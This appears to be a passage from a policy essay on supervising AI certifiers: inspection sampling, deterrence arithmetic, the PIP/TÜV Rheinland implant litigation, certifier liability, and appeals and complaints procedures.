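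Inspectors who read a certifier's files can find missing runs, unexplained exclusions and certificates that contradict the score. Their success depends on which files they choose. If 4 of 200 files hide a false pass, a random sample of ten has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. If all four are among the 40 files with scores just inside the threshold, a random sample of ten from those 40 has a 70% chance. Inspectors should still draw some files from the whole set, or certifiers will learn which files are never checked. Even a thorough inspection would probably miss a tester who had invented a complete and consistent set of data.

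Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal hazards that no test covered and products that changed after certification. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone died. But these reports arrive after the harm, and many errors are never reported. For example, an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will seldom find out why.

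Withdrawing a certifier's licence doesn't uncover anything, but it gives certifiers a reason to fear the other checks.

### When does a false pass stop paying?

Let *c* be the share of certificates that a supervisor checks, *d* the chance that a check exposes a false pass, *L* the certifier's loss if that happens, and *G* its gain from the false pass. Cheating does not pay if

*cdL* > *G*.

Suppose a false pass keeps a client worth $50,000, exposure would cost the certifier $2 million in fines and lost business, and a check has a 50% chance of exposing the false pass, as in the back-check above. The two sides are equal when

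*c* = 50,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 5%.

The supervisor therefore has to check at least 5% of certificates, and the certifier must not be able to predict which ones. If a check costs $40,000, checking 5% of certificates adds $2,000 to the average cost of each.

A certifier that cheats repeatedly is harder to deter, because it gains from each false pass but can lose its business only once. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that checks are independent and that the certifier is exposed after its last false pass.

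| False passes | Total gain | Chance of exposure if the supervisor checks 5% | Expected loss | Share the supervisor must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | 5% |
| 10 | $500,000 | 22% | $450,000 | 5.7% |
| 20 | $1 million | 40% | $790,000 | 6.8% |
| 30 | $1.5 million | 53% | $1.06 million | 9% |
| 40 | $2 million | 64% | $1.27 million | No share is enough |

Penalties should therefore grow with the number of false certificates. The supervisor could also review all of a certifier's other files after finding one false certificate, which would make repeated cheating riskier.

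Small firms may have too little to lose for penalties to deter them. A certifier with only $500,000 at stake would need checks on 20% of its certificates. The licensing agency could require such a firm to deposit money that it would forfeit if caught. Insurance is a poor substitute for a deposit because an insurer that paid the penalty would remove much of the deterrent.

### When there are only two or three certifiers

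A regulator may not dare to withdraw a certifier's licence if that would leave developers with nobody to certify their products, and the certifier will know this. Suppose the $2 million loss comes entirely from losing the licence, and the certifier thinks it has a 25% chance of losing it if exposed. The supervisor would then have to check 20% of certificates instead of 5%. If the certifier thinks the chance is only 5%, the supervisor would have to check every certificate.

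Financial auditing faced this problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four large firms. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. The US Justice Department agreed not to pursue the charge if the firm paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

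A small market also weakens the other checks. If only two laboratories test the same sample and their results differ, the organiser can't tell which is wrong. If two certifiers back-check each other, they can agree to be lenient, or each can try to ruin its only competitor. Government laboratories or universities would be better back-checkers if they had the access and expertise.

Regulators need penalties they can impose without causing too much disruption. They could suspend a certifier for one kind of test, ban the individuals responsible, or fine the firm while it keeps working under supervision. They also need a plan for certificates that a penalized certifier has already issued. Under the EU AI Act, certificates from a notified body that has lost its designation can stay valid for nine months, but only if the authorities confirm that there is no risk and another notified body takes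 responsibility. The second condition could be hard to meet if the only other notified body is fully booked.

### Poly Implant Prothèse and TÜV Rheinland

A lawsuit can punish a certifier even when its regulator won't. The fullest test of this is the case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unauthorised silicone gel instead of the approved Nusil gel. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed.

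PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its implants in 2004. Its auditors checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company never tested the implants, because EU rules required it to certify the quality system. A French court found that TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance.

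PIP's purchasing records showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of these implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but had not falsified the Nusil figures, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had examined the purchasing department but did not act on the mismatch. The French health products agency discovered the substitution in a two-day inspection in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later.

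TÜV Rheinland had a serious defence. It argued that an auditor would need grounds for suspicion before it made sense to compare quantities of gel and implants, because doing so meant picking one material out of many and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that incident data would not have revealed the fraud, because PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel whenever they learned of an upcoming audit, and French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

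In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They did have to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and national courts reached opposite conclusions.

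Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on PIP's documents. The last German claim ended in 2023. TÜV Rheinland says that more than 240 German decisions went in its favour and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland is liable. A court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, and it paid victims €5.8 million before an appeal court cleared it in 2015, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in 2018. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld the company's liability and accepted 13,456 claimants, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model.

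In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault against TÜV Rheinland. It accepted that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, and that a visit would have exposed the fraud. But it quashed the order to pay damages because the lower court had held the company responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris appeal court had chosen September 2006 as the starting date, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reported that the dispute would go to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments could also be appealed.

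Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards averaging €16,555 to 13 women. In January 2024 a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, about the same average, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal. If all 13,456 claimants accepted in 2021 received that average, the total would be about €223 million, though the dispute over dates may exclude many of them.

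French law on fault now looks fairly settled. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

The French approach gives certifiers better incentives. A certifier that has to act only on signs it has noticed has a reason not to look for them. The French courts held TÜV Rheinland responsible for a mismatch in records that its auditors had checked. The EU has since required unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers. A certifier of AI systems could similarly compare the number of test runs on a developer's computing bills with the number in its report.

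### Should people be able to sue AI certifiers?

The same split between countries could recur with AI. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that the AI Act gives victims no right to sue for damages. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but apply to manufacturers, not certifiers. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal, which would not have covered certifiers either. Victims must therefore rely on national law. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance but doesn't make clear whether it must cover claims by the public. Langenbucher thinks the requirement more likely covers only claims by the provider.

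Liability also depends on whether a certifier acts in a public or private role. In Germany, the state is liable for claims when TÜV organisations inspect cars, because they are exercising public authority, but not when they certify products as private contractors.

Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI certifiers, which would hold them liable even when they have done nothing wrong. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so nobody can predict how a court would rule, and insurance would be expensive. Certifiers might protect themselves by demanding pointless precautions. They also see only part of a system, so another party could often prevent the harm at lower cost. The public, however, may read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. Langenbucher would rely instead on accreditation, independence rules and published test methods.

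These are good arguments against strict liability, but the one about vague terms is much weaker when a certificate rests on a threshold. If the scheme fixes the measure, the number of trials and the decision rule in advance, a court can check whether the certifier followed them without having to decide what fairness means.

Supporters of immunity fear that nobody will enter the market without it. Suppose a certifier earns $500,000 for assessing a frontier model and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay $10 billion for a disaster. Its expected liability is $1 million, twice the fee. A small firm would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, but its owners might still prefer less risky work. Liability would make certification worse if only reckless firms stayed in the market.

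Medical devices offer some indirect evidence for this fear. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for notified bodies and the devices they certify. In 2023 it had to postpone deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies to recertify existing devices in time. But stricter rules and the extra work caused that shortage, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

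The PIP case also shows why victims might want to sue the certifier. The manufacturer was bankrupt, and its managers could not have compensated tens of thousands of women. The courts also examined the certifier's conduct in far more detail than the public had seen. Under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which would allow lawsuits over catastrophes only for wilful misconduct, victims probably could not have sued the certifier for overlooking a mismatch in the purchasing records.

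Limiting certifiers' liability could keep most of the deterrent without ruining honest firms. A certifier that followed the written procedure and kept complete records would be protected, even if the system later caused harm. One that skipped a required check or ignored an anomaly in its own records would be liable up to a cap, though the cap would not apply to fraud. If the cap were $4 million and the certifier had to pay it from its own funds, checking 2.5% of certificates would be enough to deter the single false pass in the earlier example.

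A $4 million cap would fall far short of compensating the victims of a large disaster. The developer, its insurers or a public fund would have to pay the rest. Trying to get it from a small testing firm would bankrupt the firm and recover little of the money.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals and complaints can correct mistakes without anyone going to court. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have a procedure for both, and the people who decide must not have been involved in the certification work at issue. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, and lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority.

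An appeal must not become another way to get a waiver. The panel should decide only whether one of the scheme's listed faults occurred or someone miscounted the result. It could then order a new test or correct the arithmetic, but it could not certify a system with a failing score.

Appeals correct only wrongful failures. In the example of 1,000 systems, the test failed 40 compliant systems and passed 20 that were in breach. Developers of the 40 may appeal, but no developer will appeal against a pass it didn't deserve. The main way to reopen those 20 cases is through complaints from customers, researchers and competitors, who need to be able to see the threshold, the score and the version tested.

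A complaint should lead to a new measurement, because complainants can select the worst examples. But a good system will sometimes fail a retest by chance, so a competitor that could keep forcing retests would probably get it taken off the market eventually. In the 400-trial example, the scheme could withdraw a certificate only if a retest found 28 or more failures, which is enough to prove a breach, and order a larger test if it found between 13 and 27. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 98% chance of losing its certificate at the first retest.

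If a complaint concerns a danger that no threshold covers, the certifier could use its limited power to refuse or suspend a certificate while the scheme's owner decides whether to add a test.

Warnings also have to reach the certifier. In the French litigation, the claimants pointed to earlier signs of trouble with PIP's implants, including a US refusal to approve them in 2000 and reports of ruptures from British authorities. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it about the US decision and that the rules did not require anyone to send it incident reports. An AI scheme could require regulators and developers to send such information to the certifier, and could record when it arrived. It could also accept confidential complaints from a developer's staff, since PIP's employees knew they were hiding gel from the auditors years before the French inspectors found it.
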